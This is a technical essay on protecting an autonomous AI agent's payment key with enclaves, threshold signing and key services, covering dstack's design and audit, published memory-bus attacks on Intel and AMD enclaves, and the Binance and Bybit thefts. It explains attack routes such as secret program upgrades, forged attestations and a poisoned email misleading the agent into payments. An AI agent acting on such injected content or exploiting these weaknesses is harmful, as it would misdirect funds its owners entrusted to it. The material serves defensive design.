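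To keep a rollback from restoring a used FROST nonce, the enclave should hold its nonces only in memory and never seal them.

### What a measurement is worth without the source

A measurement is meaningful only if somebody can connect it to code that people have read. The surest way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source gets a bit-for-bit identical program and therefore the same measurement. One competent person can run the build and publish the result for everybody else.

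Few projects let outsiders reproduce their enclave builds. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues examined 115 enclave deployments in *They don't care about this* (2026), and 88 of them lacked the source code, a reference to compare it with, or both. The researchers reproduced seven of the remaining 27 from public documentation and three more with the developers' help, so about 91% of the 115 could not be reproduced. Most of the deployments used SGX. None of the three that used TDX was reproducible, but three is too few to judge TDX by.

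The identifiable causes of mismatched measurements were often mundane. Microsoft's CCF gave a different measurement until its developers revealed the name of the folder they had compiled it in. Versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server created a new certificate during every build, which changed the hash each time. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed for repeatable builds were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no specified build system. Ten of the 12 developers interviewed said they didn't prioritise or consider reproducibility.

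All five TDX registers have to match. When Wilde and colleagues rebuilt the TDX version of software from Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, only two matched. They couldn't explain why the other three differed, and the developers didn't reply.

An alternative is to compile the program inside an enclave. *Kettle* (2026) describes such builds, in which an attestation links the source to the finished program. *Attestable Audit* (2026) applies the idea to private source code by attesting the hash of the source alongside the program's measurement. Outsiders still need someone they trust to read the hashed source. Zhou and colleagues build dstack's key service inside an enclave because they find reproducible builds impractical for complex applications. This saves work, but an attacker who can forge attestations could fake both the build record and the evidence of what is running.

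### TEE_HEE

On 29 October 2024, developers from Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots launched TEE_HEE, a bot that posted on X and had its own Ethereum key. They wanted to prove that no human was posting on its behalf. The bot's main program, memory database and credentials were in a TDX virtual machine running dstack, with no remote login for administrators.

The program requested its quote immediately after taking control of the X account and put the account's name in the report data. For anyone who trusted Intel's hardware and had checked the code, the quote showed that the attested program had taken control of that account. The quote also identified the program, but outsiders could only partly check this.

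Phala, the company behind dstack, goes through the check in *truth of AI Agent*. At the time, dstack recorded the hashes of the root filesystem and the application together in RTMR3, and replaying the log gave the value in the quote. But RTMR1 and RTMR2 were all zeros. A register stays at zero until software adds something to it, so a verifier would not have found the kernel's hash in RTMR1.

Nous Research wrote that anybody could download the code and reproduce the measurement, but Phala acknowledged that the base system wasn't yet fully reproducible. The developers also couldn't publish the file that defined the application, because it contained passwords for outside services. Phala instead offered a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data. The proof showed that the hidden file had the attested hash and named the published program.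 It didn't reveal the file's other settings, which could affect how the program behaved.

The language model ran outside the enclave. The bot sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to models, and its creators said they trusted OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. Anyone who altered the replies could have influenced the posts without tampering with the enclave or changing its measurement. X was also outside the enclave and could have suspended the account.

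The creators admitted that they could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine the bot ran on.

They had also limited the bot's independence in advance by programming it to print the account credentials to a log seven days after launch, so that the administrator could recover the account or pass it to a new AI. This was a sensible precaution for an experiment, and anyone who read the code could see it. But someone who checked only the quote could have been misled. Once the credentials were in the log, the administrator could log in and post as the bot, yet the quote would still have had a valid signature and the same measurements.

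## Running the agent at several providers without copying its key to each

TEE_HEE stopped whenever someone unplugged its one machine. The treasury's founders could avoid this by running their agent at three providers or by keeping spare machines ready. Each of those machines would need a way to sign as the agent.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post on ethresear.ch, explains that adding operators makes tampering easier to catch but secrets harder to protect. Its author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves. If several operators run the same program, one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong result, because its own result will differ. But every operator that holds a whole secret is one more place to steal it. Choosing operators in different countries doesn't solve this if each has the full secret, because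 a government only has to compel the one within its reach.

The proposed remedy is multi-party computation, in which machines compute on shares of a secret and none of them has access to the whole. Adding operators then makes the secret safer. However, the machines must constantly exchange messages, which takes time and capacity and adds network traffic. The exchange is slower when the machines are further apart.

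That overhead would be very high if the founders applied the method to everything the agent processes, but they need it only for the signing key. Joint signing with FROST takes perhaps half a second per payment, even when the signers are on different continents. Each provider's enclave would still contain the agent's prompts and records in readable form, but nobody can sign a payment with those.

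Comparing outputs works badly for trades, because honest copies of a language model may choose different ones. The copies could instead check a proposed payment against the same invoice and spending limit, a check on which honest copies should agree. Only one copy should start payments, because otherwise two may pay the same invoice.

### How a key service lets an agent move

A key sealed to one chip can't follow the agent to another machine. A key service solves this. It is a separate set of machines that gives keys to enclaves after checking their attestation. The service in dstack, the system by Zhou and colleagues, doesn't store a key for each application. It calculates them from one secret, the root key, with a key derivation function (KDF). This function takes a secret and a label and returns a new key. The same inputs always give the same key, and nobody can feasibly work back from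 it to the secret. In simplified form:

signing key = KDF(root key, application's identifier)

The service can therefore recreate the treasury agent's signing key for any machine that qualifies. It derives other keys in the same way:

| Key | Identifiers used | What a second copy of the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Application | The same key |
| Key for encrypted settings | Application | The same key |
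| Disk key | Application and individual machine instance | A different key |

Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* describes how this works on two clouds. On Google Cloud, the agent runs in a TDX virtual machine and connects directly to the key service. On AWS, it runs in a Nitro enclave, which has no network connection or permanent storage, so a program on the host relays its encrypted messages. In both cases, the key service releases the derived key only if the agent's measurement is on its approved list.

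An agent could move from Google to AWS this way and keep its public key, as long as the founders register both versions under the same application. They have to approve each version separately because the two clouds measure programs differently.

The key service also has to run at some provider. In dstack's *Nitro-KMS Walkthrough*, it runs on Google Cloud, and an enclave on AWS fetches its keys from there. That agent needs both companies every time it restarts, so it is easier to stop than an agent that depends on only one. A second key service at another provider would fix this, but it would also need the root key, so the founders would again have to choose between copying a key and splitting it into shares.

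### Copying the root key or sharing it

Zhou and colleagues describe two ways for a key service to hold its root key. In the simpler one, the service's first node generates a random root key and sends a copy to each new node after checking its attestation. The service can recover as long as one node survives. In the other, the nodes hold Shamir shares of the root key, so a thief has to compromise a threshold number, t, of them.

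With the 5% figures used earlier, splitting the root key 3-of-5 instead of copying it to five nodes cuts the risk of theft from 22.6% to 0.12%, and the founders would lose little availability. A root key also needs more protection than a single agent's key, because a thief with the root key can derive the keys of every application the service supports.

Shares also make it easier to recover from a leak. The nodes can refresh the shares, whereas a leaked full copy of the root key means replacing that key and, with it, every agent's signing key.

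Sharing does make derivation harder. A KDF scrambles its input instead of just adding and multiplying, so the nodes can't each apply it to their own share and add up the results. They need a heavier joint computation, but they run it when a machine starts, not for each payment, and Zhou and colleagues don't expect speed to be a problem.

Their 2025 paper presents both options as already developed, but Phala's 2026 documentation doesn't support this for the service it runs. Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* lists the root key among the remaining risks, as "currently a single point of trust" inside the key service's enclave, and mentions multi-party computation as a future plan. Phala's older network of SGX machines also lacked multi-party computation, as Zhou and Yin acknowledged in an earlier post. According to dstack's deployment guide, a new node requests the root keys from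 an existing one, and after the two have verified each other, they derive identical keys. Adding nodes this way makes the service more reliable but also creates more places from which the root key could be stolen.

### The whole signing key still reaches the agent

Even if the root key were split into shares, each machine running the agent would receive the whole signing key. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, a dstack machine receives a complete ECDSA private key for signing from the key service at startup and saves it in a file with its other keys before launching the application. If the agent runs at three providers, three enclaves have the whole key.

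The next table compares the arrangements, again assuming a 5% chance of a break-in at each machine and no flaws shared between machines. It counts only theft of the key itself.

| Arrangement | Risk of theft | What has to be running for a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Root key copied to five nodes, agent at three providers | 33.7% | One of the agent's machines |
| Root key split 3-of-5, agent at three providers | 14.4% | One of the agent's machines |
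| Root key split 3-of-5, agent at one provider | 5.1% | The agent's machine |
| Signing key split 3-of-5, agent at three providers without a share | 0.12% | One of the agent's machines and three shareholders |

Almost all the risk in the second row comes from the agent's own three machines, so splitting the root key among fifty nodes would barely change the total.

In the last arrangement, the five shareholders keep their shares and the agent asks them for signatures. Its machine sends a proposed payment with an attestation, and three shareholders check both and sign jointly. When the agent moves to another provider, the shareholders have to accept the new machine, but no key moves with the agent.

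The difference matters most after a break-in. An intruder who controls the agent's enclave can request payments in either case. If the key shares are held elsewhere, the intruder can't get any more payments signed once the holders stop responding. An intruder who has copied a derived key can keep signing from any computer until the founders move the money.

The drawback is that three shareholders have to be online for every signature, and they need rules for deciding which requests to accept. A derived key is probably good enough for an agent that holds little money. But the treasury's founders wanted no single party to be able to take the key, and a service that delivers the whole key to each rented machine doesn't meet that requirement.

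### Cutting off a compromised machine

Zhou and Yin, in *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, assume that attackers will sometimes break into an enclave, and they try to limit what an intruder gets. In their draft, the key that encrypts an agent's stored data also depends on an epoch, a number that goes up at regular intervals:

sealing key = KDF(root key, deployer, program's hash, nonce, "seal", epoch)

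Suppose the epoch changes every night, and on Tuesday the founders learn that someone has broken into the machine at provider B. They tell the key service to stop sending keys to that machine. On Wednesday the storage system re-encrypts the agent's records under a new key, which only the other machines receive. Those machines keep working, and the intruder can no longer read or change the records, even if the compromised machine deletes nothing. Machines also erase old keys once they have new ones, so someone who breaks in on Tuesday can't decrypt backups from the week before.

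Zhou and Yin's design does not include detection of break-ins. Until someone notices one, the compromised machine keeps receiving each new key like any other machine.

Epochs also do little to protect the signing key. Including the epoch in its derivation would give the agent a new public key every night, so the signing key has to stay the same. An intruder who has copied it can therefore keep signing after Wednesday's refusal. A smart-contract wallet or public registry could record each night's key, but the founders would again have to decide who may change the entry.

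### The secret upgrade

A key service gives keys only to approved programs, but someone decides what gets approved. Zhou and Yin describe how a dishonest deployer could abuse this:

1. The deployer publishes a harmless program, and people trust it with their data.
2. The deployer asks the key service to accept an update. It is the deployer's own program, so the service has no reason to refuse.
3. The update copies out the secrets. The request passed directly between the deployer and the key service, so outsiders saw nothing.
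4. Another update restores the harmless version and removes the evidence.

Anyone who checks the attestation afterwards will find the original measurement. The malicious version only needs to run for a moment to copy the signing key, and the copy still works after the program is back to normal.

In Zhou and Yin's formula, an update changes the program's hash and therefore the key. The version that zkSecurity examined is more convenient but leaves the keys more exposed, because an approved update receives the old keys. By default, an application's identifier in that version is a hash of its first configuration, and later updates don't change it.

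Zhou and Yin point out that requiring several people to approve each update isn't enough by itself, since those people could also do all of this in private. So the two require every change in who may receive a key to start on a blockchain, where anyone can see it.

This makes a theft visible but doesn't prevent it. The public entry is only a hash, so somebody has to match it to source code and read the code. If the approval takes effect at once, the key may be stolen before anyone has looked. A compulsory delay helps more, because if a suspicious hash appears 48 hours before the approval takes effect, the founders can move the treasury's money to another key before the new program receives the old one.

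### Who can change the approved list

In dstack, more people can approve a program that hands over the key than customers might expect.

Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* describes two kinds of smart contract. Each application has its own contract, where the application's owner decides which program configurations and physical machines may receive keys. Phala says it can't write to this contract. Phala runs the second kind, which is shared by all customers on a given blockchain and lists the approved operating-system images and key-service nodes.

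Lit Protocol's live service uses dstack's key service. Lit's *Upgrade Governance* states that no single party can push code to its enclave. Two of four signers have to approve each new version's hash, and a separate step deploys it. Before approving, signers are meant to recompute the hash from the published configuration and review what has changed. But the shared contract is controlled by two of three signers for Phala. If they approved a malicious key-service program, it could request the root keys from an existing node in the documented way, and Lit's signers would have no vote on the approval.

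Lit Protocol also has no delay, so an approval takes effect as soon as the signers execute it. Old versions stay on the list until two signers remove them. This makes it easy to go back after a faulty release, but anyone who can deploy software there can also bring back a version with a known flaw, and the key service will give it the keys.

dstack does not require several approvers or a delay. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes a basic setup in which one administrator changes the list and the change applies immediately. For live systems, Phala recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, approval by two-thirds of them, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours. The delay applies to every change, including emergency removals, so if the founders discover a flaw in the approved program, the key service will keep giving keys to that program for one to three more days.

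They could avoid this with a contract that delays additions but not removals. According to Phala's *Multisig Governance*, any contract that can authorise new hashes can own the application's list. The guide also warns that collecting signatures makes an urgent fix take minutes or hours instead of seconds.

Some of the power over the list lies outside the contracts:

- The public record itself is optional. dstack's deployment guide also offers a simple authorisation server that reads the approved list from a settings file, outside any enclave. Whoever can edit that file can carry out the secret upgrade without leaving a public trace.
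- The key service learns what is on the blockchain from outside servers. A dishonest one could report a measurement as approved when it isn't, so Phala advises checking several independent ones.
- The owner can allow any genuine machine to receive keys instead of naming each one. This makes moving between providers easy, but the machine could be in a thief's own office.

Whoever controls the list can also bypass the treasury's threshold. If two people can approve a new program for all five shareholders' enclaves, they can take a 3-of-5 key. It would be safer for each shareholder to keep its own list and approve updates independently.

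### What the audit of dstack found

Two consultants from zkSecurity reviewed dstack's operating-system image, its attested connections and the software that requests keys between 26 May and 13 June 2025. The key service itself was outside their scope.

Their one high-severity finding was that dstack started the virtual machine with firmware configured to trust the host, even though the system is meant to protect the agent from the host. The standard firmware has two configurations, and the developers switched to the other one.

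Other findings show that a program can change while its attestation still looks valid. The key service in the project's test setup never checked a program's configuration against an approved list, so a malicious host could add a script that ran before the application and the service would still release the original keys. The developers extended the documentation in response, and the current guide warns against using the development setup for real deployments.

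The configuration file could also name a software image by a label such as "latest". Someone with access to the image store could then replace the image behind that label without changing the file's hash, which is what the enclave measures. The developers agreed to tell users to name images by their exact hash. Phala's assurance that nobody can introduce a new image under an approved hash is true only for customers who follow this advice.

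A host could also replace an agent's encrypted settings, because anyone can obtain the public key that encrypts them. The host can't read the old settings, and it can only substitute settings whose names the application allows. If one of those is the language model's address, the host could connect the treasury agent to a model the host chose. zkSecurity reports that the developers documented the risk and planned an authentication mechanism.

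The quote checker also ignored Intel's lists of revoked certificates, so it could have accepted an attestation from a processor whose key had already leaked. The developers have fixed this.

These flaws were all mistakes in what the software measured, checked or trusted by default, and none involved breaking an enclave's memory protection. Several of the remedies depend on customers reading the instructions. The founders would also want the key service audited before relying on it, because it holds the root key.

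### How other key services divide the work

Oasis also combines enclaves with public approval of updates for agents. In Oasis' *Decentralized Key Management*, a smart contract on its Sapphire network keeps the agent's key encrypted and decrypts it inside an enclave for each signature. Oasis writes that no developer or node operator can access the key. This protection depends entirely on the enclave, because the contract signs with the whole key.

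Marlin protects its root secret better in storage. The creator encrypts it to a threshold network, whose members must cooperate to decrypt it and can require that conditions be met first. A root server in an enclave then derives keys for applications, so it needs the decrypted secret while it runs. Each application still receives its own key.

The other approach is for a service to keep the key and perform the operation on request. iExec's *Key Management Service (KMS)* does this for encrypted data. It keeps a private key inside a TDX enclave, and when an authorised user needs to decrypt something, it calculates a one-off secret for that purpose and sends only that. A compromised user can't steal the service's key, but the enclave holds the whole key, so the service becomes the target for attackers.

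Zama, which develops tools for computing on encrypted data, removes that weak point in the threshold version of its service. According to *Core Client*, four machines run a joint protocol for every operation by default, and operators can add more. Of these services, it is the closest to the treasury's plan of leaving shares with the shareholders, although Zama built it for encrypted data, not payments. The same software also has a centralised mode for testing or secure hardware, in which one machine does everything, so a customer has to find out which mode an operator is running.

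## What is left when an enclave is broken

The holders of the treasury's key shares, the agent's machines and the key services all rely on enclaves to hide memory from whoever owns the hardware. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection on servers with Intel and AMD processors. To carry out these attacks, someone has to open the server and fit an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and the memory.

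### What the researchers obtained

Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device costing less than 50 euros to access memory that the processor should have protected. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it affects Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4, an older generation of server memory.

The WireTap attack, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without altering it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the team extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes from a machine that Intel's checks still rated as fully trusted. The equipment was second-hand and cost less than $1,000.

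Much of the same team (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) then extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail*. They extracted attestation keys that work for both SGX and TDX, again for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they took signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine.

| Attack | What it affects | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
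|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including the ability to change it |
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD machine |

The attestation keys are the worst loss, because anyone who has one can forge a quote on an ordinary computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX quote that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense. It puts the time needed for the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes.

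### Why Intel and AMD can't patch it

The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value. Suppose an enclave stores "yes" at some address and an observer sees the value 7F. If 7F appears there again an hour later, the observer knows the enclave stored "yes" again, without decrypting anything. A signing program looks up stored numbers in an order that depends on its key, so such repetitions can reveal the key.

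Intel's older SGX for desktop computers mixed a value that changed with every write into its memory encryption. That version could protect only 512 MB, so Intel dropped the changing value on servers to protect up to 1 TB. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can alter the encryption engine in existing processors, so those chips will always have the weakness. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic at present.

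Neither Intel nor AMD treats these physical attacks as a defect in its product. Intel responded to the first two by pointing to a 2021 publication that put such attacks outside the protection it offers, and it didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It recommended an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors, which gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect memory addresses. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists those processor generations as affected by the DDR5 attack and leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no mitigations, because AMD too considers physical attacks outside the protection it offers.

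This position is defensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts that company to guard them. It doesn't help a network where strangers run the machines, because the enclave has to keep out the same people who have physical access to it.

### An attack without physical access

A 2026 attack on AMD processors doesn't even require opening the server. AMD derives a separate attestation key for each firmware version, so that someone who breaks an old version can't forge reports for a newer one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how to extract the root secret behind all these keys, using only software, from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker with that secret can forge reports for any firmware version. Extracting it takes full control of the host, which a cloud provider's administrators have and an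 intruder might gain.

The attack starts from a vulnerability that AMD disclosed in 2021. Customers could previously deal with that vulnerability by checking the firmware version in the attestation report, but an attacker can now forge that version. AMD's reply that the earlier disclosure made action unnecessary is therefore unconvincing. Because the attack works remotely, a guarded building doesn't protect against it. The treasury's founders should keep their shares off Milan machines.

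### Secret Network and the master key

Users of Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, encrypt their transactions, and validators decrypt and process them inside SGX enclaves. All the validators' enclaves hold the same master key, called the consensus seed, so breaking one enclave exposes the whole network.

sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers did this in 2022, using a software-accessible flaw in Intel processors. They bought an inexpensive PC, registered it by following the network's public instructions, and extracted the seed from their own machine. The flaw had been public since 9 August, but Intel was giving hardware makers time to distribute updates and had not yet begun rejecting unpatched machines. Secret's developers blocked all new registrations on 4 October, three days after the researchers had confirmed the problem. For the eight weeks in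 between, anyone with a suitable PC could have joined and kept a sealed copy of the seed to extract later.

Nobody knows whether anyone obtained the seed. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but a careful attacker could have prepared a machine without appearing in the registration records. The seed decrypts every private transaction since that chain began. Those transactions are permanently public in encrypted form, so a new seed can protect only future ones. Users' money was generally safe because the seed doesn't authorise payments.

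The 2025 attacks reached the same key in two more ways. The WireTap team joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received the seed. Chuang and colleagues read a node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. The second attack needed only an honest, correctly attested node, so better attestation alone would not have protected Secret.

A signing key copied to every machine would be just as exposed, but its owner could stop further theft by moving the money to a new key. Secret's users could not protect their old transactions by changing keys.

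### What a broken enclave means for a 3-of-5 key

An attacker who fits an interposer to one of the treasury's machines can read one share, but still has to reach two more machines, which the founders should keep in other buildings with different guards. KU Leuven warns that the attack leaves no trace, so the founders need to refresh the shares regularly without waiting for evidence of a break-in. This also protects against the kind of delayed attack that was possible at Secret Network, because a sealed share that a host copies now and opens much later won't work with the current ones.

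Forged attestations are more dangerous because the attacker doesn't have to touch any of the treasury's machines. They can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and pretend to run any number of enclaves. If machine 4 fails and the other shareholders restore its share on the first new machine that presents a valid attestation, the attacker can supply that machine. If they also supply the next two replacements, they have three shares. Refreshing the shares doesn't help, because the attacker's machines are now members and receive the new shares too.

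| What the attacker has | Shares tied to five known machines | Shares available to any attested machine |
|---|---|---|
| An attestation key from a server they bought | No shares | One share for each place they can fill |
| The memory of one treasury machine | One share | One share, plus any others they can get with a stolen attestation key |
| The memory of three treasury machines | The whole key in effect | The whole key in effect |

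With open admission, the threshold protects the treasury only if the attacker can't fill three places. A network that often replaces members or admits new ones gives the attacker many chances to do so. A key service that delivers a complete signing key is more vulnerable, because one forged attestation is enough to obtain the key. Chuang and colleagues report that they could break the TDX guarantees of every application that relies on dstack.

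An attacker can also profit without getting a key share. If the shareholders sign payments for any machine that appears to run the agent's program, an attacker with a forged attestation can request payments directly. The shareholders therefore need to know which machine the agent is on as well as which program it runs.

### Known chips and mixed makers

Every current Intel and AMD server processor with these protections has a unique chip ID, which a verifier can find in the attestation or the maker's certificates. Sakurai explains that the ID is still useful after an attack because the maker's certificate ties each attestation key to its chip. A thief with a stolen key can lie about what program is running but can't pass the key off as another chip's. If attackers forge a quote with the key from their own server, the quote will show that server's chip ID.

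The founders of a five-member treasury record the five chip IDs, and no other machine can receive a share. They should also tie each ID to one share. If the software only checks that a chip is on the list, someone who breaks machine 1 can use its attestation key to pose as the replacement for machines 2 and 3. When a machine needs replacing, the founders have to approve the new chip, and anyone who can approve one alone could add a machine of their own.

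A large open network can't list its members in advance, but it can limit each chip to one share. For a 100-of-150 key, an attacker would then have to buy and break 100 servers instead of using one stolen attestation key 100 times. With a threshold of three, the rule adds only the price of two more servers to the attack.

Using hardware from several makers limits forgery in a similar way. If the founders reserve two places for Intel machines, two for AMD and one for something else, someone with a stolen Intel attestation key can obtain at most two shares. But Intel and AMD machines share a weakness. Both use deterministic memory encryption, so a technician with an interposer and access to the buildings that house the machines can read shares from either.

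The fifth place is hard to fill. Sakurai had to test Arm's equivalent, CCA, in an emulator because no production hardware was available. Amazon's Nitro enclaves have a separate attestation key, but they don't encrypt memory, so their protection from physical attack depends entirely on Amazon.

### Endorsements of who holds the machine

A list of chip IDs is only as reliable as the founders' knowledge of where the chips are, and founders who rent their servers have never seen the machines. A custody endorsement, which is a signed or witnessed statement of who physically controls the machine behind an attestation, supplies the missing information.

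Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), is a short signed file containing a machine's identifier, its owner's name and the dates between which the statement is valid (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). A verifier checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the identifier in the file matches the one in the attestation. Either the owner, a cloud provider or a company that manages the machines signs the file, rather than Intel, so the verifier has to decide whose signatures to accept.

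The format has no way to cancel a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. If a provider endorses a server in 2026 and sells it in 2028, the server could be in the buyer's home and still appear to belong to the provider until 2031. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods and, when a machine changes hands, a factory reset that gives it a new identifier. The seller should do the reset before delivery, because a dishonest buyer has a reason to skip it.

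The tools for platform ownership endorsements are new. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a notice Benny_Intel posted on Intel's support forum, announced a first release that could only extract identifiers. By July 2026, Bronk and colleagues could cite open-source programs that also create, sign and check endorsements. Their specification is still a draft and covers only Intel machines.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm. An organisation signs a certificate for each of its chip IDs and publishes a list of the certificates it has withdrawn, so it can stop vouching for a stolen or sold machine without waiting for the hardware maker. In a prototype, checking a certificate added about five milliseconds. AMD's own mechanism, VLEK, gives each cloud provider attestation keys that identify the provider as the source of a report. Shen and Qin note that VLEK depends on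 the chip's ordinary attestation key for secure delivery, so their attack may also undermine VLEK on Milan processors.

Proof of Cloud, run by an alliance of organisations that includes several blockchain projects, is for cases where the provider won't sign anything. It has three levels:

- At level 1, people verify that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control, and the alliance records its chip ID.
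- Level 2 links the attestation to a second piece of evidence from the provider's own equipment.
- Level 3 adds continuous monitoring, because a machine can move after the witnesses have left.

Level 2 is based on a design that Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) tested on Google Cloud in *Proof of Cloud*. It uses a TPM, a security chip or its virtual equivalent, which records the software a machine loads at startup and signs the record with a key that the cloud provider has certified. The enclave's registers record much of the same information, so a verifier can compare the two records. This should catch an attacker who combines an attestation from a machine at home with a TPM statement from a real cloud server. Chuang and colleagues showed that the danger is real by passing off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own.

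The comparison needs registers that software can extend after startup. TDX has them but SEV-SNP doesn't, so this design doesn't yet work on AMD machines. Using a TPM also adds its own flaws, and Sakurai cites an earlier attack on TPMs that needed no physical access.

| Reply | What it proves | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved chips | The machine is one that the list's keeper has chosen | In use |
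| POE | The signer says that a named owner controls this Intel machine | Tools available, specification in draft |
| TEE Anchor | An organisation says that it manages this machine | Prototype |
| Proof of Cloud, level 1 | Witnesses found the machine under a provider's control | In use, but early |
| Proof of Cloud, level 2 | The enclave and a provider-certified TPM belong to the same machine | Tested by researchers, not deployed by mid-2026 |
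| Proof of Cloud, level 3 | The machine has stayed under the provider's control | Not deployed by mid-2026 |

According to the ethresear.ch post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission checks beyond attestation or added them. For the treasury, a list of five chips with an endorsement from each provider is probably enough. Witness visits make more sense for a network whose members don't know each other.

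One reader of that post asked whether the argument came down to "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The author replied that the attacks require physical access to the machine, and that a large provider's data centre prevents this. He conceded that endorsements don't protect against a government that can compel the provider. They also don't stop the provider's own maintenance staff, whom KU Leuven names among the people who could get that access.

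Signing takes three of the five shares, so a provider with two can't sign even if it lies about where both machines are. That protection disappears if one organisation endorses all five machines and the shareholders accept its endorsement of replacements, because anyone who steals its endorsement key can endorse three machines of their own. The founders should then treat the endorser as another failure domain and let it endorse machines holding no more than two shares.

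## Who decides what is signed and who can stop the agent

Endorsements and guarded buildings help keep the treasury's key shares secret, but they don't affect what the shareholders sign. Suppose three holders of a 3-of-5 key sign any payment the agent requests. An intruder on the agent's machine can then request a payment to their own account without holding a share. If each machine has a 5% chance of a break-in, the risk of an unauthorised payment is 5.1%, almost all of it from the agent's machine. Splitting the key barely helps here, although the risk of the key itself being stolen is only 0.12%. A poisoned email that misleads the agent can do the same damage without a break-in.

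### Binance: valid signatures and no sign of a stolen key

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. Binance wrote in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence of a private-key leak. It suspected that an attacker had used an engineer's laptop to reach a service container (a packaged program on Binance's servers) and submitted withdrawals from there.

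Binance published a fuller report on 3 November. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the attackers had found, on an engineer's computer, a token that let them deploy new containers. On the day of the theft they deployed one and ran a script, and Binance's preliminary findings point to unauthorised access to its internal wallet-signing service. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) adds that Binance uses multi-party computation to split control of its wallet keys among several parties. The thieves apparently didn't have to compromise those parties one by one, because they could request signatures through the service Binance normally uses.

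Blockchain records support Binance's claim that its keys are safe, though Binance has an interest in making that claim. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, found that Binance wallets on nine networks, with different types of key, "produced valid signatures for the attacker within about half an hour", as quoted in Live Trading News' *Binance* (2026). Copying all those keys would probably have been harder than misusing the system that signs with them, and TRM considers misuse the most likely explanation.

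The Ethereum theft offers another clue to whether the attackers had a copy of the key. They used EIP-7702, a feature that lets an ordinary account authorise a smart contract to act for it. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) explains that each authorisation must contain the account's current transaction number, which kept rising as Binance paid its customers. The attackers had 50 signed authorisations with consecutive numbers, and only one matched. TRM reads this as a sign that they had limited time or had to go through a request system. A thief with a copy of the key could have signed another authorisation if one failed to match.

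These authorisations specify a contract but no recipient or amount, so a limit on payment size wouldn't have blocked them. TRM recommends that exchanges refuse unexpected ones and treat a request for many at once as a sign of a break-in. The holders of the treasury's key shares can go further and sign only the kinds of message on a short approved list. A list of forbidden messages would need updating whenever a blockchain added a feature like EIP-7702.

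### What each shareholder can check

The founders can choose how much work each shareholder does before it signs:

| Design | What an intruder on the agent's machine can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders authenticate the agent's request, then sign | Make any payment | Very little |
| Each shareholder also checks its own policy | Make any payment that three policies allow | Keeping five policies up to date |
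| Each shareholder runs its own copy of the agent, and the copies vote | Propose payments, which the other copies can reject | Five times the computing, plus delays and disagreements |

Authentication is always worth having because it keeps out strangers who have not taken over the agent. A policy limits the damage if someone does take it over. The treasury's policy might allow payments only to listed contributors, up to $3,000 each and $10,000 a day in total, with no more than ten payments an hour. An intruder could still overpay a listed contributor but couldn't send money to a new address.

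Each holder of a key share has to read the recipient and amount from the exact message it is about to sign. In February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from a wallet that needed several people's signatures. An intruder on a wallet developer's machine had disguised the transaction, and according to Live Trading News, Bybit's chief executive said the signers' interface had shown the correct address. If the treasury agent sends a summary with each payment, the key-share holders' software should ignore it and decode the payment itself.

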